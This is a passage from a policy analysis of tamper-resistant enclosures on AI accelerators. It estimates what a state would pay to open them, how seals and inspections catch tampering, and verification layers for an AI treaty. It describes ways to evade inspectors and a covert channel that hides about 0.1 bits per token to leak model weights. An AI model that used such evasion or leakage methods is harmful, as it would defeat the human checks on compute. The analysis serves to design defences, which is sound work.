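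The hire price may also be for an unsuitable machine, because the most common FIB tools are too coarse for an accelerator's finest wires. If a suitable one cost $350 an hour, an attempt would cost $15,000, and the marginal cost at a yield of 0.8 would be $28,750. *Tamper Resistance* also describes how designers can force a FIB operator to work slowly by coating chips with silicon carbide or boron nitride.

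An attack that doesn't edit the chip could be much cheaper. If the restriction depends on a separate security chip, for example, the attacker might only have to get through the shell and rework the circuit board. The smartcard tables list micro-milling machines and microprobing stations in the €10,000–€200,000 range, well below the price of a top-end FIB.

The $40,000 accelerator price is an assumption. At $30,000, a rough price for an H100, the marginal cost would be $13,750 at a yield of 0.8 and $145,000 at 0.2. For a country under export controls, P should be the black-market price of a replacement, which could be higher than the list price.

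The fixed cost is the hardest to check, because nobody outside a government knows how difficult the development would be. A budget of $200 million could pay for 200 specialists for two years at $250,000 a year, 1,000 accelerators to practise on at $40,000 each, and $60 million of laboratory equipment. If development cost $1 billion instead, the average cost per device at a yield of 0.8 would be $116,250 for 10,000 devices and $26,250 for 100,000. For a large programme, an error in the fixed cost therefore matters much less than an error in the yield.

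The model can also give the yield an attacker needs. Petrie's clandestine project has a budget of $1 billion and a target of 10,000 chips. Spending $200 million on development would leave $80,000 per chip, so the project would need a yield of at least 37.5%. To stop this attacker, a designer could aim to make more than 62.5% of attempts fail.

### Machines, people and time

A state may have enough money but too few machines. To open 100,000 accelerators at a yield of 0.8, it has to make 125,000 attempts. At 40 machine-hours each, that is 5 million machine-hours. A machine that runs 6,000 hours a year leaves some time for maintenance, so finishing within a year would take

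5,000,000 / 6,000 ≈ 833 machines

At a yield of 0.2, it would take about 3,333.

If each machine cost $2 million, 833 of them would cost about $1.7 billion, more than eight times the assumed cost of developing the attack. The cost per device depends on how long the machines stay useful. If they work steadily for five years, the purchase price comes to about $67 per machine-hour, which is consistent with a hire rate of $100 per hour. But if the state has no use for them after the first year, it will have spent nearly $17,000 on machines for each accelerator it opened, compared with about $5,000 for hired machine time.

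Buying that many machines would also be conspicuous. ENISA notes that the manufacturers of the most advanced tools know who buys each one and where it is, and control most of the second-hand market. A state with its own toolmakers could avoid this, but building up production would take time.

The machines need operators. If someone had to attend each one throughout, 5 million hours would take about 2,800 people working 1,800 hours a year, or about 700 if one person could look after four machines. The operators need not be the people who invented the attack. Anderson says skilled reverse engineers are now the scarce resource in reconstructing a chip's circuits, because attackers can rent the equipment and buy the software. But most of the reverse engineering belongs to the fixed cost, since the attacker does it once per design.

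Suppose opening enclosures remained handwork, and each attempt took an expert a full month, or 180 hours, at $200 an hour. Labor would cost $36,000 per attempt, and the marginal cost would be $55,000 at a yield of 0.8, which a rich government could pay. But 125,000 attempts would take more than 10,000 expert-years, and few countries have 10,000 such experts to spare. A team the size Petrie and Aarne imagined, say 2,000 experts, would need about five years. If attempts do take this long, Ansari is right that the attack doesn't scale, but more because of a shortage of experts than because of the expense.

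Small targets are much easier to reach. With 100 machines, a state could make 15,000 attempts a year and open 1,000 accelerators a month at a yield of 0.8. After about two months, it would have as many as DeepSeek used to train V3, but opening 100,000 would take more than eight years. At a yield of 0.2, matching DeepSeek's number would take about eight months.

### Automation and practice

An attacker can spend more on development to make each attempt cheaper and more reliable. For example, a robot can mill every shell along the same path, and software can stop it as soon as a sensor reading looks wrong. Suppose another $300 million of development cut the cost of an attempt to $2,000 and raised the yield from 0.8 to 0.9. The marginal cost would fall from $16,250 to about $6,700, saving about $9,600 per accelerator, so the investment would pay for itself after roughly 31,000 accelerators.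 It would make sense for an attacker who wanted 100,000 accelerators but not for one who wanted 2,000.

Practice has a similar effect, and it could make early results very misleading. Suppose the attacker fails in 80% of its first 100 attempts, and each doubling of total attempts then cuts the failure rate by a fifth. By the 100,000th attempt, the failure rate would be about 9%, and only about 13% of all attempts would have failed. The average marginal cost over the whole programme would be about $11,500, whereas an estimate based on only the first 100 attempts would have been $185,000.

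There is no evidence that attacks on enclosures improve at this rate. Attackers learn from a failure only if they can tell what went wrong, and a device that destroys itself may destroy the clues. Manufacturers can also slow the learning by varying the enclosures. If the sensors were placed differently in each batch of 5,000, a robot's path that avoided the sensors in one batch might set off the alarm in the next. The manufacturer would have to do this before it sold the devices, without knowing which attack it was trying to disrupt.

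### What else the state could spend the money on

A state will open enclosures only if it has no better way to get the same computing power. The figures below are again illustrative, and are for a state that already owns restricted accelerators and wants unrestricted ones.

| Option | Assumptions | Cost per accelerator | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open its own | Yield of 0.8 | $16,250, plus a share of the fixed cost | Machines and skilled people |
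| Open its own | Yield of 0.2 | $185,000, plus a share of the fixed cost | Stock of accelerators to ruin |
| Smuggle | 50% above a price of $40,000 | $60,000 | Supply of unrestricted accelerators |
| Rent | $3 an hour for three years | $79,000, including power and buildings | The owner's cooperation |
| Use domestic chips | $20,000 each, with 40% of the performance | $50,000 for the same performance | Factory capacity |

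Opening accelerators the state already owns is by far the cheapest option at a yield of 0.8, but the most expensive at 0.2. Ignoring the fixed cost, opening one costs the same as smuggling one at a yield of 0.45. If the state doesn't own any accelerators yet, it has to buy one for every attempt. The cost per working accelerator is then (v + P)/y, or $56,250 at a yield of 0.8, which is only slightly less than the assumed price of a smuggled one.

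Smuggling on this scale is realistic. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, October 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. That averages about 225,000 a year, more than twice the 100,000 devices in the example. The estimate is very uncertain. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner that court cases and journalists had revealed more than ten smuggling schemes. The known schemes give only a minimum for the total, and nobody knows whether half of all smuggling stays hidden or 90%.

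Smuggling unrestricted chips on that scale limits how much an enclosure can achieve. Raising the cost of opening an enclosure from $100,000 to $200,000 makes no difference to a state that can buy an unrestricted chip for $60,000. Better enforcement would raise that price. Feldgoise and his colleagues at CSET favour checking where a chip is by timing its signals to trusted servers. They expect this to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but they think it is impossible to know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

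Once every new accelerator comes with an enclosure, smuggled ones are restricted too, so smuggling only gives the state more devices to attack. Older unrestricted accelerators would still be for sale, but they would make up less of the world's computing power each year.

Renting accelerators that stay abroad can help a state get round an export ban, but it doesn't help if they enforce the same rules as the state's own accelerators, or if the cloud company checks what its customers are doing. A state that can make enough of its own chips avoids foreign hardware controls and may never need to open an enclosure, so a treaty would have to cover its chip factories as well.

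### When speed is worth more than money

An enclosure that fails four times out of five could still be good enough for commercial regulation. Suppose removing the restriction would save a company $10,000 per accelerator in licence fees and paperwork. Opening one costs $16,250 even at a yield of 0.8, so the company would lose money on each one. It would also risk fines and its supply of future accelerators.

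The same enclosure would be nearly useless against a government that wanted the computing power for a military or political lead. Opening 100,000 accelerators would cost it $1.8 billion, including development, less than half of the $4 billion it paid for them. At a yield of 0.2, the cost would rise to $18.7 billion. No company would spend that to open $4 billion worth of hardware, but states have spent such sums on projects they considered decisive. The United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, more than $30 billion in today's money.

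At a yield of 0.2, this government could not open 100,000 accelerators within a year, because it would need 500,000 accelerators to attack and thousands of machines. It could still achieve smaller goals. To open 2,048 accelerators in three months at that yield, it would need about 270 machines, 10,240 accelerators to attack and $380 million on top of the development cost.

The state can also develop the attack before it needs it. It could spend five years preparing in secret on a few hundred accelerators, keep the machines ready, and renounce the treaty only when it was confident of the yield. Other countries would then have only as much warning as it took to open the accelerators. The years of development included in an estimate of the fixed cost would not add to that warning, because they would already be over.

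For a treaty, the number of accelerators a state could open per month may therefore be more useful than the cost of opening each one. This number equals the machine-hours available per month, divided by the machine-hours per attempt and multiplied by the yield. A designer who can't make an attack unaffordable might still make each attempt take 400 machine-hours instead of 40. With 100 machines and a yield of 0.8, the state would then open 100 accelerators a month instead of 1,000, and matching DeepSeek's 2,048 accelerators would take about 20 months instead of two.

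### Measurements that would replace the guesses

A red team, a group hired to attack a system in order to test it, could measure most of these inputs.

| Input | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Fixed cost, F | Hours, equipment and ruined devices up to the first success that the team can repeat |
| Cost per attempt, v | Labour by level of skill, machine time by type of machine, and materials |
| Yield, y | The result of every attempt, and the stage at which each failure happened |
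| Loss per failure, P | Whether the alarm destroyed the accelerator or left parts that still work |
| Effect of practice | Time and result of each attempt, in order |

The most useful step would be to have the first team write a script for the attack and ask technicians who had never seen the enclosure to follow it. In the certification tables, exploitation means someone else following a script, but evaluators often only estimate how that would go. A trial would show directly whether the attack depends on a few rare experts. If the technicians matched the first team's yield after a week of training, a state could probably expand the work quickly, but if they ruined every device, the first team's success would be weak evidence of what a large programme could do.

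Estimates should record machine time and labour separately. ENISA counts unattended time at a third of its length, because a machine can work 24 hours a day and a person only eight. This is convenient for producing a single score, but the score doesn't show whether the attacker would run out of people or machines first.

The team would also need many more attempts than a typical demonstration involves. If it succeeded in 4 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the yield would run from about 6% to 44%, so with the same v and P as before, the marginal cost could be anywhere from about $63,000 to $745,000. Around 60 attempts would be enough to estimate the yield to within about ten percentage points. Those attempts would cost about $800,000 in labour, machine time and ruined accelerators at a yield of 80%, and about $2.3 million at a yield of 20%. Both totals are less than 0.1% of the $4 billion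 that 100,000 accelerators would cost.

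## Whether finding the tampering afterwards is enough

After removing a restriction, a covert adversary still has to restore the enclosure well enough to fool an inspector, which takes time and can go wrong. Petrie and Aarne's case for verifying a treaty with tamper evidence therefore depends on how often inspectors would notice a careful repair. Nobody appears to have published that rate for secure enclosures. The nearest evidence comes from seals, which are much simpler.

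### How quickly researchers defeated seals

A seal is a loop, strap or sticker meant to show whether someone has opened a door or container, not to keep anyone out. Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that spent years attacking seals. The team counted a seal as defeated only if they could open it and then restore or replace it without detection. Cutting it off didn't count, because an inspector would see that it was missing.

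*Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) reported 289 attacks, and each seal tested was defeated by at least one of them. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) gave results for 244 designs, including 46 in use somewhere for nuclear safeguards.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat a seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Tools and supplies for the first attack | $78 | $5 |
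| Supplies for each repeat | 62 cents | 5 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

These times don't include practice, and Johnston says it often took much longer to become proficient. Spending more on a seal hardly helped, since each extra dollar added only about 0.3 seconds to the attack. Electronic seals hardly helped either, and inspectors tended to believe the electronic reader even when the seal was obviously damaged.

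At these rates, defeating 100,000 seals would take about $62,000 of supplies and 2,300 hours, a little more than one person's working year. Petrie and Aarne cite the 2002 study as evidence that Cold War seals were weak, but many of the seals in it were in use for critical applications at the time of the study. They expect that a state would still struggle to defeat seals across a whole data centre unnoticed. If so, the difficulty would come from the cameras and people around the seals.

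An enclosure should be much harder to restore than a seal. Someone who cuts through a foil whose electrodes are a tenth of a millimetre wide has to rejoin them so that the foil gives the same readings as before. The seal results are a better guide to how people inspect things than to how long that repair would take.

### What made seals work better

About 60% of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, and another 30% had more complicated ones. Most of these countermeasures involved changing how people used the seal. Inspectors can carry an untouched seal to compare with the one they are checking. Users can dispose of old seals carefully, so that nobody can collect parts for counterfeits. Inspectors also need to know the likely attacks on the seal they are checking and practise spotting them. Johnston concluded that a modest seal used with great care can work better than a sophisticated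 one used poorly. The 2002 study found that users almost never made such changes.

Experience alone doesn't seem to be enough to detect tampering. At a 2006 conference on seals, about 70 tamper-detection experts tried to pick out the food and drug packages that a student had tampered with. The experts did no better than random guessing (Johnston and Warner, 2010, *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*). In another test, Johnston's team made counterfeits of clay seal impressions using ancient materials. Volunteers misjudged nearly a third of the impressions and called too many genuine ones fake. The fakes had shrunk by 7.5–9.5%, but that was hard to see without an original alongside.

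Johnston's team also redesigned the seal. An ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence of a break-in until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to repair the damage or fit a counterfeit. The team's "anti-evidence" seals store a secret and erase it when someone opens them. One prototype, made from less than $8 of parts, displays the time of opening and a code for that minute, then erases the key that generates the codes. An intruder can copy the hardware but can't work out the code that the inspector will expect later. The inspector has to report the code to headquarters, which also proves that the inspector looked at the seal.

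A foil enclosure with a physically unclonable function is an anti-evidence seal, because the key disappears if someone damages the foil. Inspectors could test whether the device still has the key, which should be far more reliable than looking for scratches. An attacker would then have to get past the foil without disturbing it, or copy the key while the device was running. Johnston and Warner list sensor bypass, battery life and false alarms as remaining problems with their own designs.

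### What nuclear inspectors add to seals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them. Johnston and Maerli (2003), in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, call its safeguards the most important example of multinational nuclear treaty monitoring. The IAEA uses seals together with cameras, audits of each site's material and inspections, some at short notice. A 43-second attack on a seal is much less useful when a camera is recording it, because to remove the sealed material secretly, a state also has to defeat the camera and make the accounts balance before the next inspection.

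The state being inspected also has advantages. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear safeguards and security*, point out that it owns the site and has national resources, while the inspectors are absent most of the time. Sometimes inspectors are only allowed to watch while the site's own staff fit or remove a seal, and a staff member can then leave it partly open or swap it for another by sleight of hand. Surprise inspections help, as does letting inspectors take the used parts away. The inspectors are another weakness, since the IAEA did little or no background checking on them at the time.

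Cameras have similar problems. Johnston, Timmons and Warner (2007), in *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering*, argue that seals and standard encryption don't protect monitoring data well enough against electronic and physical attacks. Still, *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020) notes that weak measures give inspectors a reason to be inside a facility, where what they happen to see and hear can be very valuable.

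Accelerators are easier to count than nuclear material, and each one has its own key to identify it. But they need repairs, whereas a container of plutonium can stay shut for years. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest several ways to adapt the methods used for nuclear material. A registry would list who owns each device and, ideally, where it is. Each device would record when it was switched off, and its owner would have to explain the gaps. A trusted party would install tamper-resistant cameras.

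Inspectors can't choose devices at random without a complete registry, so they have to start at the factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates continuous monitoring of chip factories, including audits of their stock, as highly feasible within a year.

### How many devices inspectors have to check

The sampling calculation for altered chips at the factory also works here, but inspectors may look at an altered device and miss the tampering. If a state has altered t of its N devices, and inspectors notice the tampering on an altered one with probability d, each random inspection has a dt/N chance of exposing the state. The chance that at least one of n inspections does so is about

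1 − (1 − dt/N)<sup>n</sup>

The formula allows inspectors to choose the same device twice, which makes little difference when they check 300 out of 100,000. The chances of catching the state with those numbers are as follows.

| Devices altered | d = 1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 26% | 14% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 2,048 (as many as trained DeepSeek V3) | 99.8% | 95% | 46% |
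| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% |

Even fairly careless inspectors would probably catch a state that altered 10,000 accelerators. But altering ten could be enough to steal a model's weights or to build bridges between limited clusters, and inspectors would usually miss this even if they spotted every altered device they checked. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten, they would have to check about 26,000 devices, more than a quarter of the total.

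An agreement therefore needs to specify the smallest violation inspectors must be able to catch. The IAEA uses 8 kg of plutonium, roughly what a state would need for one bomb. For AI, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a compute threshold, the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. Random checks work well if breaking the rules takes thousands of accelerators, but if a few dozen are enough, the agreement needs another way to detect cheating.

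Frequent checks can make up for a low d. Suppose a state opens 1,000 accelerators a month, the rate estimated earlier for 100 machines, and inspectors check 300 at the end of each month. With d at 0.5, they have a 78% chance of catching the state in the first month and a 99% chance by the end of the second, when the state has opened almost as many accelerators as DeepSeek used. With d at 0.1, the chances are 26% and 59%.

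This calculation assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of detecting tampering, which may be wrong. A d of 0.5 could mean that half of all repairs leave a visible mark, or that there is a 50% chance the state has found a repair nobody can detect. In the second case, 300 checks would have only a 48% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered devices, and more checks could not raise that chance above 50%.

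Inspectors also wrongly suspect untouched devices. The conference experts who were guessing would have flagged untouched packages as often as altered ones. If inspectors wrongly suspected 1% of untouched accelerators, they would wrongly suspect about three in a sample of 300. If the state had altered 1,000 of its 100,000 devices, the sample would also contain about three altered ones, so at least half of the suspicions would probably be false. The agreement would need a second, more thorough examination before anyone accused a government of cheating.

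Thorough examinations take time, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that on-site inspections can only be so thorough. If two people spent an hour on each device, 300 devices would take 600 person-hours, or about a month for a team of four.

### Devices that inspectors never see

A state can keep an altered accelerator out of the sample by saying it has broken. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) use Meta's figures for Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 hours of accelerator use. That comes to 48 a day among 100,000 accelerators. If one in ten of these failures left a dead accelerator, the state could expect to lose about 146 a month, and could easily hide ten altered ones among them.

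A large programme would be much harder to hide. At a yield of 0.8, opening 1,000 accelerators a month would ruin another 250, raising the number of dead devices to almost three times normal. At a yield of 0.2, the state would ruin 4,000 a month. A self-destruct mechanism could therefore make tampering easier to detect even if the state could still afford it.

Aarne and Petrie would require owners to dispose of failed devices in a way that others can verify, for example by sending them to a trusted facility for destruction. The facility would have to check that it had received the right device. A dead accelerator can't prove its identity with a key, so a state might send a convincing copy and keep the original running. Inspectors could make this harder by recording each device's unique physical marks beforehand.

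A state can also refuse an inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating a refusal as a violation of the agreement's procedures and a sign of a more serious one, which nuclear inspectors can already do. Otherwise, a state could wait until inspectors named the 300 devices they wanted to see, then find an excuse not to show the few it had altered. A state given long notice could also repair or replace those devices before the inspection.

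Random checks of declared accelerators reveal nothing about secret data centres. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for those, for instance by studying satellite images and watching for AI researchers whose behaviour suddenly changes.

### When detection doesn't stop a state

Finding the tampering is useful only if someone acts on it. Roberts argues in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that nuclear safeguards can't be relied on to react quickly enough to a diversion, and that there is no consensus on how to handle countries that may be breaking the rules. An AI agreement could have the same problems. By the time governments had examined the evidence and agreed on a penalty, the state that tampered might have finished training the model it wanted.

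Tamper evidence helps even less against a government that openly renounces the agreement. At that point, only permanently disabling the accelerator helps, because an expired licence would stop it only until someone bypassed the licence check.

Tamper evidence can still force a state to choose between secrecy and speed. To avoid discovery, it has to open few devices, restore each one carefully and account for its failures. Without secrecy, it can work much faster, but other countries learn that it has broken the agreement. A state might avoid this choice by secretly developing the attack on a few hundred devices and opening the rest only after it renounced the treaty. By the formula, 300 random checks would have only a 45% chance of finding one of 200 altered devices, even if inspectors recognized every altered device they checked. If the state had reported those 200 as broken, inspectors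 might never get to examine them.

### Relying less on the enclosure

Other kinds of monitoring could catch what seals and enclosures miss. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, describe six layers of verification for AI projects that use thousands of chips for months:

- security features in the AI chips
- network taps, which copy data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
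- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They think a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. Even partial versions could be useful together. If each of the six layers had a 40% chance of catching a violation, and the layers worked independently, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 95%. In practice, layers would sometimes fail together. For example, a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both the interviews and the whistleblower programmes.

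Baker and colleagues consider the layers that depend on people the easiest to start with, but say it is unclear how well they would work. They expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems, including how to build a tamper-proof server enclosure. This approach therefore still needs enclosures, but some of the equipment could sit in small clusters that both sides guard, where no state would have months alone with it.

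Cankaya and colleagues go further, designing a gateway that doesn't need a processor both sides trust. Like the kind described earlier, it fingerprints all the data entering and leaving a cluster. Inspectors receive only the fingerprints, called hashes, and the operator later sends the data behind a random sample of them to a secure facility for checking.

Each side can supply some of the equipment, because the other side can watch what it does. Passive splitters divide the light in an optical fibre, so the operator gets a copy of everything that goes to the inspectors and can confirm that it contains only hashes. The gateway needs random numbers to overwrite parts of the traffic where the operator could hide a message. To produce them, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can control the result.

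The sampling argument works better here than it does for seals. According to Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records, however much data the cluster handles. This is the same formula with d equal to 1, because a computer can compare hashes exactly and this step doesn't depend on an inspector's eyesight.

The remaining weakness is in the AI's answers. Running the same model twice can give slightly different results, so the facility has to tolerate small differences when it repeats the work. An operator could use that tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word) the model produces. At full capacity, a cluster of 200,000 accelerators could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Cankaya and colleagues think making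 the models' calculations exactly repeatable could prevent most of this leakage.

The gateway doesn't directly prevent a secret computation whose results stay in the building, and it can't stop someone from carrying results out on a drive. Cankaya and colleagues leave physical monitoring to others. They haven't built the device yet, but they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

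### A trial of the inspectors

The value of d is missing for enclosures. Petrie and Aarne propose developing a tamper-evident enclosure for deployment within one to three years, ideally tested by an outside red team. The red team would show whether someone can restore the enclosure after opening it. The trial should also include inspectors who don't know which enclosures the red team has opened.

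In a trial, five red teams could each open and restore 40 enclosures, which organisers would mix with 300 untouched ones. The teams should get design documents and spare units, as in the break-in test proposed earlier, and leave a small mark inside each enclosure to prove they got in. Most of the enclosures could contain heaters instead of accelerators to make the trial much cheaper. All 500 should first spend several months in a working data centre, so that the untouched ones collect the usual dust, scratches and signs of repair.

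The organisers should report each team's results separately, because a state would use the best method it could find. If inspectors detected the tampering in every enclosure from four teams and in none from the fifth, the average d would be 80%. But the true d for the fifth team's method, which is what matters for a treaty, would probably be below about 7%. The untouched enclosures would show how often inspectors wrongly suspect tampering. If they suspected none of 300, the true rate would probably be below 1%.

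The d that inspectors need depends on how many devices they can check. To have a 90% chance of catching a state that has altered 1,000 of its 100,000 accelerators, they need a d of about 0.76 if they check 300, or about 0.38 if they check 600. The trial should therefore limit inspectors to the time they would have on a real visit, and record whether extra time or a reference enclosure helps them. It should also compare inspection by eye with an electronic check of the enclosure's key. If the electronic check caught the fifth team's work, designers would know that the enclosure was good enough and the inspectors needed better tools.
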